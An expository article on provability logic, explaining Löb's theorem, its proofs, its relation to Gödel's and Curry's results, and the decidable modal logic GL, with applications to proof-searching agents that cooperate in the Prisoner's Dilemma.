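# Provability Logic and Löb's Theorem as Tools for Analyzing Self-Referential Agents

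## What is a self-referential agent, and what logic is needed to study one?

Provability logic is the branch of mathematical logic that studies "it is provable that" as an operator on sentences, much as other modal logics study "necessarily". Its central result, Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns sentences that would follow from their own provability. In the last two decades, researchers in game theory and artificial intelligence have used this logic to work out what a program will do when its choice depends on proofs about itself, or about other programs that are reasoning about it.

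Two programs that read each other's text to decide whether to cooperate are an example of self-referential agents. Each program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. The first program's action depends on what it can prove about the second, which depends on what the second can prove about the first. Patrick LaVictoire, whose explanation appears in *New report* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, describes the general situation as an algorithm that considers its own output as part of the universe.

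### A game between programs

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row scores one point more by defecting whatever Column does, getting 3 instead of 2 if Column cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same holds for Column. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, though both could have had 2 by cooperating. Because they play only once, neither can reward or punish the other later.

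Now suppose each player submits a program to play for them. Each program reads the other's source code and then returns C or D. X(Y) = C means that program X cooperates when given the source code of Y. The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, developed this version of the game from a suggestion by the economist Ken Binmore. R. Preston McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, turned the idea into a general theory. He defined a program equilibrium as a choice of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one.

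All three used a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In Howard's imaginary tournament of five such self-recognisers and five unconditional defectors, where each program plays every other once, each self-recogniser scores 13 and each defector scores 9. But as Howard pointed out, two self-recognisers will defect against each other if they differ by a few extra spaces in one line. A better program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent is written.

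### Simulating the opponent, and proving things about it

Simulation is the obvious way to predict what an opponent will do, but it never ends if both agents begin by simulating each other. Suppose X begins by simulating Y on the input X, and Y begins by simulating X on the input Y. The simulated Y then starts a simulation of X, which starts another simulation of Y, and so on. Each simulation must wait for the one inside it to finish, so none returns an answer.

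Howard considered a repair in which the program simulates its opponent for N steps, copies the opponent's move if it has halted by then, and otherwise defects. This program always halts. But when it plays a copy of itself, each program needs more than N steps because it spends N steps simulating the other, so both simulations time out and both programs defect. Cleverer simulation-based designs also avoid running forever. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that run their opponents' programs and find them relatively robust.

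An agent can avoid the regress by searching for a proof of bounded length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write out such agents in Python. The search goes through every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order and runs a proof checker on each one. There are finitely many strings and each check ends, so the search ends whatever the opponent is like. The method is too slow to be practical, since the number of strings grows exponentially with k.

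A proof can also establish what an opponent does without tracing its execution. For example, DefectBot's single line of code is enough to prove that it defects. The length of the proof can still affect what an agent does. Critch and colleagues consider an agent that defects if it finds a proof, within k characters, that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise. With k = 10 it cooperates with DefectBot because no proof fits into ten characters, but with k = 10⁹ it finds one and defects.

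Critch and colleagues show that two proof-searchers can reason about each other without an infinitely long proof that X proves that Y proves that X proves, and so on. The claim "a proof of φ exists" is one sentence of fixed length, and a general argument may establish it without writing out the proof of φ. Many people expect an infinite regress here, which Critch and colleagues compare to a stack overflow (the crash that follows when a program calls itself without end).

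The limit k complicates calculations, and much of the theory drops it, letting an agent cooperate if a proof of any length exists. A program that follows this rule may never stop, because a search without a limit runs forever when there is no proof to find. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) therefore treats an agent as a formula of arithmetic. The agent cooperates if the formula is true of its opponent and defects if it is false, so it has a definite action even when the corresponding search would never stop.

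### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

The agents usually write their proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its vocabulary consists of 0, a successor function s (s(0) is 1, s(s(0)) is 2), addition, multiplication, equality and the usual logical symbols, including ¬ for "not", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "if and only if". Its axioms state that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors, and they give step-by-step rules for computing sums and products. PA also includes induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and s(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it.

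A formal proof is a finite list of formulas. Each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as modus ponens, which leads from A and A → B to B. A proof of 1 + 1 = 2, with the purely logical steps left out, runs:

1. s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0), by the axiom x + s(y) = s(x + y).
2. s(0) + 0 = s(0), by the axiom x + 0 = x.
3. s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)), by putting line 2 into line 1.

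Checking such a list takes no insight, and a computer can do it.

Sentences of PA are only about numbers, so proofs and programs have to be coded as numbers before PA can deal with them. *Provability Logic* (Church, 2019) does this with prime factorization. Each symbol gets a number, and the code of a string is the product of the first prime raised to the number of the first symbol, the second prime raised to the number of the second symbol, and so on. If the symbol 0 has number 1 and the symbol = has number 2, the formula 0 = 0 gets the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the formula, because a number has only one prime factorization. The same method codes whole proofs and the source code of programs, so "program X returns C on input Y" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, whatever programming language X is in. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the code of φ.

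Since a machine can check proofs, the relation "y is the code of a proof of the sentence with code x" is computable. PA can express every computable relation and settle each particular case of it. There is accordingly a formula Prf(x, y) for this relation, and with it one can define the box:

□φ is the sentence "there is a y such that Prf(⌜φ⌝, y)".

**The diagonal lemma.** Coding also makes self-reference possible. For every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves

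ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

Informally, ψ is equivalent to the claim that ψ itself has the property F. The construction resembles a program that prints its own text. Consider the instruction:

*Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who carries out the instruction writes down an exact copy of it. The instruction contains a template and a quotation of the template, but no complete copy of itself. Following it combines the template with the quotation to produce the copy.

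In arithmetic, a formula's code serves as its quotation. Let d be the function that takes the code of a formula A(x) and returns the code of A(⌜A⌝), the formula with A's own code substituted for x. This function is computable, so PA can express it. Let θ(x) be the formula "d(x) has the property F", and let ψ be θ(⌜θ⌝). Then ψ is the claim that d(⌜θ⌝) has the property F. By the definition of d, d(⌜θ⌝) is the code of θ(⌜θ⌝), which is ψ, so ψ refers to its own code. An agent's definition can refer to the agent's own source code in the same way.

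### Three laws for the box

The symbols ⊢ and □ both express provability in PA, and confusing them is a common source of error. We write ⊢ φ to state, from outside PA, that PA has a proof of φ. The sentence □φ is a claim about numbers, written in PA's own language. It is true exactly when ⊢ φ, but PA may or may not be able to prove it.

Löb isolated three conditions that connect the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, they are a useful modification of the more complicated conditions that Hilbert and Bernays introduced in 1939.

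- **D1.** If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ. If PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that the sentence has a proof.
- **D2.** ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). PA proves that its provable sentences are closed under modus ponens.
- **D3.** ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA proves that if φ has a proof, then the existence of that proof is itself provable.

D1 holds because any proof of φ has some code p. PA can verify Prf(⌜φ⌝, p) and infer that such a number exists. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ and adding χ as the last line gives a proof of χ. D3 requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA, which takes a lot of work that lecture notes, including Church's, usually omit. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, supply the details in Lean 4, where a computer checks every step of a proof. Their work covers the three conditions, the diagonal lemma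 and both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and they know of no earlier full mechanization of those theorems entirely within arithmetic.

D1 applies only to sentences that already have proofs, so it does not give ⊢ φ → □φ for every φ. One counterexample is the sentence G with ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, which we get by applying the diagonal lemma to "x is not provable". If PA proved G, it would prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence. So if PA is consistent, G has no proof, and G is therefore true, because it is equivalent to its own unprovability. If PA proved G → □G, then together with G → ¬□G it would prove ¬G, which is false.

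### Truth, provability and failed searches

This argument used two assumptions about PA. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. If ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1, the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can be unsound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA cannot prove ¬□⊥, so adding the false axiom □⊥ ("PA is inconsistent") to PA gives a theory that is consistent but unsound. An agent that relied on an unsound theory might cooperate because it proved that its opponent would cooperate, even though the opponent actually defects. Barasz and colleagues, like Critch and colleagues, assume soundness when they argue that their agents are safe from this.

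The table shows how the notions come apart, for one true sentence and one false one, on the assumption that PA is sound.

| | Meaning | φ is 1 + 1 = 2 | φ is 0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | φ is true of the numbers | yes | no |
| ⊢ φ | PA proves φ | yes | no |
| ⊢ □φ | PA proves that φ has a proof | yes | no |
| ⊢ ¬□φ | PA proves that φ has no proof | no | no |

The last cell is surprising because no proof of 0 = 1 exists, yet PA does not prove this. Nor does PA prove of any other sentence that it has no proof. A contradiction implies anything, so ⊢ ⊥ → φ, and D1 and D2 turn this into ⊢ □⊥ → □φ. The contrapositive is ⊢ ¬□φ → ¬□⊥. If PA proved that some sentence φ has no proof, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The discussion of LaVictoire's primer, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, uses the example "2 + 2 =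 5 is not provable", which is true but not provable in PA.

Failing to find a proof therefore does not prove that none exists. If a machine tests 0, 1, 2 and so on as possible codes of a PA proof of 2 + 2 = 5, PA can confirm each rejection separately, but it cannot prove that the machine will reject every number.

When a proof search is limited to k characters, the obstacle is length. A complete record of a failed search proves that the search failed, but it must cover every string of up to k characters, so it is vastly longer than k. A second agent with the same limit could not find that proof, and it is often hard to tell whether it could find a shorter one.

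### Stronger theories: PA+n

Agents sometimes have to prove that a proof search will fail, because a failed search may be what makes an opponent defect. To make this possible, we let them reason in a theory that takes PA's consistency as an axiom. PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent.

PA+1 thus adds ¬□⊥. For PA+2 we need to express the consistency of PA+1 with the box, which always refers to proofs in PA. PA+1 proves a sentence φ exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ, so a contradiction in PA+1 would give a PA-proof of ¬□⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥. So PA+1 is consistent if PA does not prove □⊥, and the new axiom is ¬□□⊥. In general, the axiom that takes PA+n to PA+(n+1) is ¬□…□⊥ with n+1 boxes. All these axioms are true if PA is sound.

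In an example from Barasz and colleagues, PA proves that DefectBot defects against any opponent X. PA therefore also proves that if it could prove that DefectBot cooperates with X, it would be inconsistent: ⊢ □(DefectBot(X) = C) → □⊥. PA cannot prove that no such proof of cooperation exists, but PA+1 can, because it has the axiom ¬□⊥. This fact is needed to predict the behaviour of FairBot, an agent that cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 proves this, while PA does not, even though the source code is the same.

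## Why does Löb's theorem hold?

Suppose a program returns C if it finds a PA proof that it returns C, and returns D otherwise. Its definition seems to permit either result. Either a proof exists and the program finds it and returns C, or no proof exists and it returns D. Löb's theorem shows that the proof exists, so the program returns C.

### Henkin's question

The logician Leon Henkin asked about the corresponding sentence in 1952, in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. The Gödel sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin's question concerned a formula with some code q which expresses that the formula with code q is provable. Such a sentence H satisfies

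⊢ H ↔ □H.

Henkin asked whether H is provable or independent, meaning that the theory proves neither H nor ¬H. Halbach and Visser (2014) suggest in *The Henkin Sentence* why he did not ask whether the theory might refute H. If PA proved ¬H, it would also prove ¬□H, but if PA is consistent, there is no sentence that it can prove to be unprovable.

The remaining two options are hard to decide between. We know that G has no proof because a proof of G would lead to a contradiction. But if H has a proof, then □H and H are both true, and if H has no proof, then they are both false. Both descriptions are coherent. One might guess that H has no proof, because it is hard to see how a proof could start when proving H requires proving that a proof of H exists.

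Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. He accepted any formula P(x) for which PA proves P(⌜φ⌝) exactly when it proves φ. Halbach and Visser explain his point with two simpler examples that Henkin himself suggested:

- The first predicate is "x is provable or x is K", where K is the sentence that applies this predicate to K. PA proves K at once, because K is K.
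- The second predicate is "x is provable and x is not K", where K is now the sentence that applies this second predicate to K. PA refutes K, because K is not different from itself.

Both predicates are true of exactly the sentences that PA proves, yet one gives a provable Henkin sentence and the other a refutable one. In his review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that "a is provable or is equal to q" is a different proposition from "a is provable", even though the same sentences satisfy both. Kreisel had left open whether the Henkin sentence is provable for the ordinary formula, "there is a y that codes a proof of x".

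### The theorem and its proof

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that H is provable when the box has its ordinary meaning. The first version of his paper dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and Löb credited the journal's referee with suggesting a more general statement. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

**Löb's theorem.** For every sentence φ, if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

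Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. Since ⊢ H ↔ □H, we have ⊢ □H → H, and the theorem gives ⊢ H. The theorem also settles the opening example. If φ is "the program returns C", PA can prove □φ → φ from the program's source code, so PA proves φ.

In outline, the proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose ψ has a proof. Then PA proves "if ψ is provable, then φ", and it also proves that ψ is provable, so it proves φ. The hypothesis □φ → φ then gives φ. This shows that if ψ is provable, then φ. That conditional is equivalent to ψ, so we have proved ψ. Hence ψ is provable, and φ follows.

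Here is the same argument inside PA, on the assumption that ⊢ □φ → φ:

1. ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of line 1.
3. ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 4 by D2 again.
6. ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
7. ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. ⊢ □ψ → φ, from line 7 and the assumption ⊢ □φ → φ.
9. ⊢ ψ, from line 8 and the other half of line 1.
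10. ⊢ □ψ, from line 9 by D1.
11. ⊢ φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 8. Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ, including false ones. If φ is ⊥, for example, line 1 becomes ψ ↔ ¬□ψ, so ψ is a Gödel sentence. Line 7 is then the familiar fact that PA is inconsistent if it proves its Gödel sentence.

The argument also never needs more than two boxes in front of ψ, so it avoids an infinite regress of proofs about proofs. It is constructive, because a computer given a proof of □φ → φ could follow the eleven lines and write out a proof of φ. The new proof is longer than the old one, which matters if an agent can only search for proofs up to a fixed length.

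The proof uses only the diagonal lemma and conditions D1, D2 and D3. Löb listed five conditions, but Halbach and Visser note that these three are enough. How we code formulas as numbers therefore doesn't matter, nor does which of the usual proof systems we choose. The proof doesn't apply to Henkin's predicate "x is provable and x is not K" because that predicate violates D2. Payor's lemma, a related result that bears on cooperating agents, needs only D1 and D2.

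Some predicates that have nothing to do with provability satisfy the three conditions, such as "x = x", which is true of every number. Halbach and Visser explain why this doesn't undermine Löb's answer. Löb wanted to show that all provability predicates give the same result, so his conditions only had to include every one of them. Kreisel needed genuine provability predicates as examples because he wanted to show that different ones give different results.

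### The internal form

Löb's theorem is a statement about PA, made from outside. PA also proves a version of it, for every sentence φ:

⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

PA proves the internal form of Löb's theorem, that if □φ → φ has a proof, then so does φ. One could show this by formalizing all eleven lines of the proof in PA. Halbach and Visser, like Church, give a shorter proof by applying Löb's theorem to the internal form itself.

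Let B be □(□φ → φ) and let C be □φ, so that we want to show ⊢ B → C. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to show ⊢ □(B → C) → (B → C). We therefore reason in PA, assume both □(B → C) and B, and derive C:

1. □B, from B by D3, since B begins with a box.
2. □C, from □(B → C) and □B by D2. This is □□φ.
3. □φ, from B and □□φ by D2. This is C.

We can also recover the theorem from its internal form. If ⊢ □φ → φ, then D1 gives ⊢ □(□φ → φ), and the internal form gives ⊢ □φ. Combining this with ⊢ □φ → φ gives ⊢ φ.

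The outer boxes in the internal form, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, are necessary. Without them, the formula is (□φ → φ) → φ, which PA does not prove in general. When φ is ⊥, this formula is equivalent to □⊥, the false claim that PA is inconsistent. For Löb's theorem to apply, □φ → φ must be provable, not just true.

### A second proof, from Gödel's theorem

Löb's theorem has a shorter proof for readers who already accept Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Incompleteness and provability logic* credits Kripke with showing that Gödel's theorem implies Löb's for PA. The argument uses PA+¬φ, which is PA with ¬φ as an additional axiom. Gödel's theorem also applies to this theory.

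Assume again that ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. PA+¬φ proves ¬φ, so by the contrapositive of the assumption it proves ¬□φ.
2. PA+¬φ is inconsistent exactly when PA proves φ, because deriving a contradiction from ¬φ is a way of proving φ. PA can verify this equivalence.
3. The sentence ¬□φ is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA+¬φ. So by step 1, PA+¬φ proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, PA+¬φ is inconsistent.
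5. By step 2, PA proves φ.

Throughout this argument, the box means provability in PA, even when we reason in PA+¬φ, so D1 can fail if we mix the two theories. The discussion of *Löb's Lemma*, an essay on an easier approach to the theorem, gives an example. PA+1 proves ¬□⊥, which is one of its axioms, but it does not prove □¬□⊥, the claim that PA proves ¬□⊥.

Conversely, we can derive Gödel's theorem from Löb's. Let φ be ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA. So if PA proves its own consistency, it proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This derivation is not circular, because the eleven-line proof of Löb's theorem does not use Gödel's.

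Substituting ⊥ for φ in the internal form gives ⊢ □¬□⊥ → □⊥, whose contrapositive is ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥. So PA itself proves that if it is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

In 1933, Gödel remarked that the principle □(□p → p) fails for provability in any formal system that contains arithmetic, since taking p to be the false sentence 0 ≠ 0 would mean that the system proves its own consistency. So PA does not prove □φ → φ when φ is 0 ≠ 0. Löb's theorem extends this to every sentence that PA does not prove.

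### Why the result is surprising

The sentence □φ → φ expresses the soundness of PA for φ, meaning that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. PA proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ, even though all sentences of this form are true if PA is sound. When PA does prove φ, the conditional is trivial, because φ then follows from any assumption.

Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If φ is the conjecture, □φ → φ means that if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. This conditional seems to contain no information about even numbers, and a mathematician would accept it without knowing whether the conjecture is true. Yet Löb's construction would turn any PA proof of the conditional into a PA proof of the conjecture.

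We can say exactly what PA is missing in this case. If the conjecture is false, some particular even number is a counterexample, and PA can confirm this by checking all pairs of smaller primes. PA then refutes the conjecture, so if it also proves the conjecture, it is inconsistent. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives

⊢ ¬□⊥ → (□φ → φ).

The missing assumption is that PA is consistent. PA+1 has this as an axiom, so it proves that if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true. But Löb's theorem also applies to PA+1, so PA+1 can prove the corresponding statement about its own proofs only if it proves the conjecture. This is one reason an agent has trouble showing that its own proofs are reliable.

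The essay *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness* states this reading in its title. The reading fits Goldbach's conjecture well, but it leaves out Henkin's sentence, H. The way H is constructed lets us prove □H → H in PA without first having a proof of H, and Löb's theorem then gives us one. An agent's source code can also provide a conditional of this kind, and we can then use the theorem to calculate what the agent does.

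### Curry's paradox

Löb's paper ends with a paradox that came from Henkin's comments as referee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) illustrates it with a sentence k, which reads "If k is true, then time is infinite."

Let k be the sentence "If k is true, then time is infinite." Suppose that k is true. Then, by the definition of k, if k is true, time is infinite. We have supposed that k is true, so time is infinite. This shows, without any supposition, that if k is true, then time is infinite. But that is the sentence k, so k is true. Therefore time is infinite.

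Something is wrong with this argument, because it would also prove that all numbers are prime. Haskell Curry published the first modern paradox of this type in 1942, using properties. Löb and Peter Geach independently gave versions in 1955 that need only the notion of truth. Unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), Curry's paradox does not need negation.

The argument runs closely parallel to Löb's proof. In the table, A is an arbitrary claim, such as "time is infinite".

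| Step | With "true" | With "provable" |
|---|---|---|
| Construct the sentence | k ↔ (k is true → A) | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) |
| Make a supposition | k is true | □ψ |
| Replace the sentence by its equivalent | k is true → A | □(□ψ → φ), by D1 and D2 |
| Use the supposition a second time | k is true | □□ψ, by D3 |
| Apply modus ponens | A | □φ, by D2 |
| Discharge the supposition | k is true → A | □ψ → □φ |
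| Return to the sentence | k | ψ, but only if ⊢ □φ → φ |

The two arguments differ at modus ponens, which gives A for truth but only □φ for provability. To prove ψ we need □ψ → φ, so we have to get from □φ to φ. The corresponding step for truth, from "A is true" to A, seems to be available for every A. But PA proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ, so the paradox doesn't arise for a false φ. If φ is 0 = 1, the argument stops at □ψ → □⊥, which is true and harmless. If PA did prove □φ → φ for every φ, Löb's theorem would give a proof of every sentence, just as Curry's argument does.

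The paradox may still arise for informal provability, meaning what anyone could establish by any correct argument. The Stanford entry points out that informal provability arguably obeys two rules. If a claim is provable, we may infer the claim, and once we have proved a claim, we may infer that it is provable. These rules let us repeat Curry's argument for the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then A". The formal box obeys the second rule, which is D1, but PA does not have the first rule in general.

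The usual response to Curry's paradox is to restrict the principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes. Alfred Tarski did this with a hierarchy of languages, in which each language can only describe truth in the languages below it. The philosopher Graham Priest, in *Inference* (2021), finds the comparison with provability less comforting, because every instance of □φ → φ is true, including those PA cannot prove, whereas on Tarski's approach some instances of the principle about truth are not true. Priest argues that since a theory of arithmetic should capture the truths of arithmetic, we should want one that proves them all.

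Such theories exist, and Löb's proof fails in them because they do not allow modus ponens in general. They prove every truth of arithmetic, but they also prove some contradictions. No one yet knows whether they prove Henkin's sentence. But they would be a poor basis for the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because those agents are safe only if their theory is sound.

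## What is the provability logic GL, and why can its formulas be decided?

The logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, captures arguments that use only D1, D2, Löb's theorem and ordinary propositional reasoning. It keeps the box and the logical connectives but leaves out the numbers. An algorithm can decide whether GL proves any given formula, whereas no algorithm can decide whether PA proves any given sentence of arithmetic. The algorithm for GL often lets us calculate what PA can prove about a proof-searching agent without writing out a proof in PA.

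### Axioms and rules

The formulas of GL contain variables p, q, and so on, the contradiction ⊥, the connectives ¬, →, ↔, ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or"), and the box. Each variable stands for an arbitrary sentence of PA. We use A, B, C and D for formulas of GL. The axioms are all formulas of the following kinds:

1. propositional tautologies, such as □p ∨ ¬□p;
2. □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
3. □(□A → A) → □A.

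There are two rules. Modus ponens leads from A and A → B to B, and necessitation leads from A to □A.

Axiom 2 is D2 and necessitation is D1. Axiom 3, called Löb's axiom, is the internal form of Löb's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it first appeared as a modal principle in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic.

The list omits D3 (□A → □□A) because it follows from the rest. To derive it, let B be A ∧ □A.

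1. A → (□B → B). Suppose A and □B. Since B implies A, □B gives □A, and A together with □A is B.
2. □A → □(□B → B), from line 1 by necessitation and axiom 2.
3. □(□B → B) → □B, which is Löb's axiom.
4. □B → □□A, because B implies □A.
5. □A → □□A, from lines 2, 3 and 4.

The derivation is hard to find without knowing which B to use. Saitou and Noguchi call it "a tedious puzzle" and simply add □A → □□A as an axiom in their Lean version of GL.

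GL does not prove □p → p. Adding □A → A as an axiom would make GL inconsistent, just as PA would be inconsistent if it proved □φ → φ for every φ. The box therefore differs from "it is known that" in most logics of knowledge, where whatever is known is true. GL does not prove p → □p either, just as D1 does not give φ → □φ for every φ.

We still have to show that GL is consistent without □A → A. This means showing that some formula has no derivation, which we can do with Kripke models.

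### Kripke models

A Kripke model has three parts: a non-empty set of worlds, a relation R between worlds, and a valuation, which fixes the worlds at which each variable is true. A world is just a point in a diagram. We write x R y if x has access to y. The connectives work at each world by their usual truth tables, and ⊥ is false everywhere. The box looks at other worlds:

□A is true at x if and only if A is true at every world to which x has access.

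We call a world x a dead end if it has access to no world. Every formula □A is true at a dead end, including □⊥, so a dead end represents a situation in which PA proves everything. More generally, we can think of the worlds accessible from x as the situations that PA does not rule out at x. The formula ◇A abbreviates ¬□¬A and means that A is true at some accessible world or, in arithmetic, that A is consistent with PA.

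Consider a model with two worlds, a and b, where a R b is the only connection and p is true at a but false at b.

| Formula | At a | At b |
|---|---|---|
| p | true | false |
| □p | false | true |
| □p → p | true | false |
| p → □p | false | true |
| □(□p → p) | false | true |
| □(□p → p) → □p | true | true |
| ¬□⊥ | true | false |

World b is a dead end, so □p is true there although p is false. Deleting a leaves a one-world model in which □p → p is false. The formula p → □p fails at a. Löb's axiom is true at both worlds under every valuation.

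### Which frames satisfy Löb's axiom

A frame consists of the worlds and the relation R, without a valuation. A formula is valid on a frame if it is true at every world under every valuation. R is transitive if x R z holds whenever x R y and y R z do. An ascending path is a sequence of worlds x₀ R x₁ R x₂ … that may repeat worlds, so a world with access to itself gives an infinite path.

**Theorem.** Löb's axiom is valid on a frame exactly when R is transitive and the frame has no infinite ascending path.

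Suppose first that the frame meets both conditions but □(□p → p) → □p is false at some world w. Then □(□p → p) is true at w and □p is false there, so w has access to a world x₀ at which p is false. Since □p → p is true at x₀, □p is false there, so x₀ has access to a world x₁ at which p is false. By transitivity w has access to x₁ as well, so □p → p is true at x₁, and we can repeat the argument to find x₂, x₃ and so on. This gives an infinite ascending path, contrary to our assumption.

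For the other direction, we show that if a frame violates either condition, some valuation makes Löb's axiom false. Suppose R is not transitive. Then there are worlds with w R x and x R y but not w R y. Let p be false at x and y and true everywhere else. Since w has access to x, □p is false at w. But □p → p is true at every world w has access to. It is true at x because x has access to y, which makes □p false at x, and it is true at the others because p is true there. So □(□p → p) is true at w and □p is false, which makes Löb's axiom false at w.

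Now suppose there is an infinite ascending path. Let p be false at the worlds on the path and true at all others. Every world on the path has access to the next one, where p is false, so □p is false and □p → p is true at every world on the path. Off the path, □p → p is true because p is. Hence □(□p → p) is true at the first world of the path but □p is false there, which completes the proof.

Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022), in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, checked this theorem by computer. They point out that no first-order formula about R can express that there are no infinite paths, though Löb's axiom can.

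The second condition becomes simpler if there are only finitely many worlds. An infinite path through finitely many worlds must return to a world it has already visited, and by transitivity that world has access to itself. So a finite transitive frame satisfies Löb's axiom if and only if no world has access to itself.

We can now show that some formulas have no derivation. Tautologies and axiom 2 are true at every world of every Kripke model, and Löb's axiom is valid on the frames just described. Both rules preserve truth at all worlds, so every theorem of GL is valid on these frames. The one-world model satisfies the conditions, so GL does not prove □p → p. ⊥ is also false in that model, so GL does not prove ⊥ and is consistent.

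### From completeness to a search procedure

Krister Segerberg proved the converse in 1971, before anyone had connected GL with arithmetic in this way. He showed that if GL does not prove A, then A is false at the root of a finite transitive tree in which no world has access to itself. The root of a tree has access to every other world, and only one path leads from it to any given world. Dick de Jongh and Saul Kripke found the result independently.

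Logicians usually prove completeness theorems by building a model whose worlds are infinite sets of formulas, but this method fails for GL. For example, any finite part of the infinite set {◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), …} can be true at a world of a finite tree. The whole set can't be true at any world in GL's frames, because that would require an endless path from that world to one where p₀ is true, then to one where p₁ is true, and so on, and these frames have no endless paths.

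Japaridze and de Jongh (1998), in *The Logic of Provability*, avoid the difficulty by using only the subformulas of A and their negations. There are finitely many of these. A world is a largest possible consistent selection from them. World w has access to v if two things hold:

- for every □D in w, both D and □D are in v;
- v contains at least one boxed formula that w lacks.

The second condition ensures that no world is accessible from itself. The main step is to show that whenever □C is missing from w, some world accessible from w contains ¬C. To find one, collect D and □D for every □D in w, and add □C and ¬C. This collection is consistent, so it extends to the world we need. If it were inconsistent, the formulas D and □D would together imply □C → C. By necessitation, axiom 2 and □D → □□D, the boxed formulas in w would then imply □(□C → C), and hence □C by Löb's axiom, contradicting the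 assumption that □C is not in w.

We can also use the proof to search for a counterexample to A by assuming that A is false at the root and working out what else must hold.

1. At each world, break up the connectives until only variables, ⊥ and boxed formulas remain. If a formula can get its truth value in more than one way, try each way in turn.
2. For every □C that must be false at a world, create a new world above it at which C is false and □C is true. For every □D that is true at the old world, make both D and □D true at the new one.
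3. Abandon the attempt if a formula would have to be both true and false at the same world, or if ⊥ would have to be true.

We can make □C true at the new world because paths cannot go on forever. If □C is false at a world, then C is false at some accessible world, and we can pick one from which no further world with C false is accessible, so □C is true there.

The search ends because each new world makes true all the boxed subformulas that were true at the old one, plus at least one more. If A has m different boxed subformulas, no path can have more than m + 1 worlds. If an attempt succeeds, the finished tree is a countermodel to A. If all attempts fail, A has no countermodel, so by completeness it is a theorem of GL.

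Take, for example, □¬□p → □q. In arithmetic, it means that if PA proves that some sentence has no proof in PA, then PA proves every sentence. The formula is false at a root r exactly when □¬□p is true and □q is false there.

- Since □q is false at r, there is a world x with q false and □q true. Because □¬□p is true at r, both ¬□p and □¬□p are true at x.
- Since □p is false at x, there is a world y with p false and □p true. Because □¬□p is true at x, ¬□p is true at y.

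□p would have to be both true and false at world y. The search had no alternative at any step, so it fails, and GL proves □¬□p → □q.

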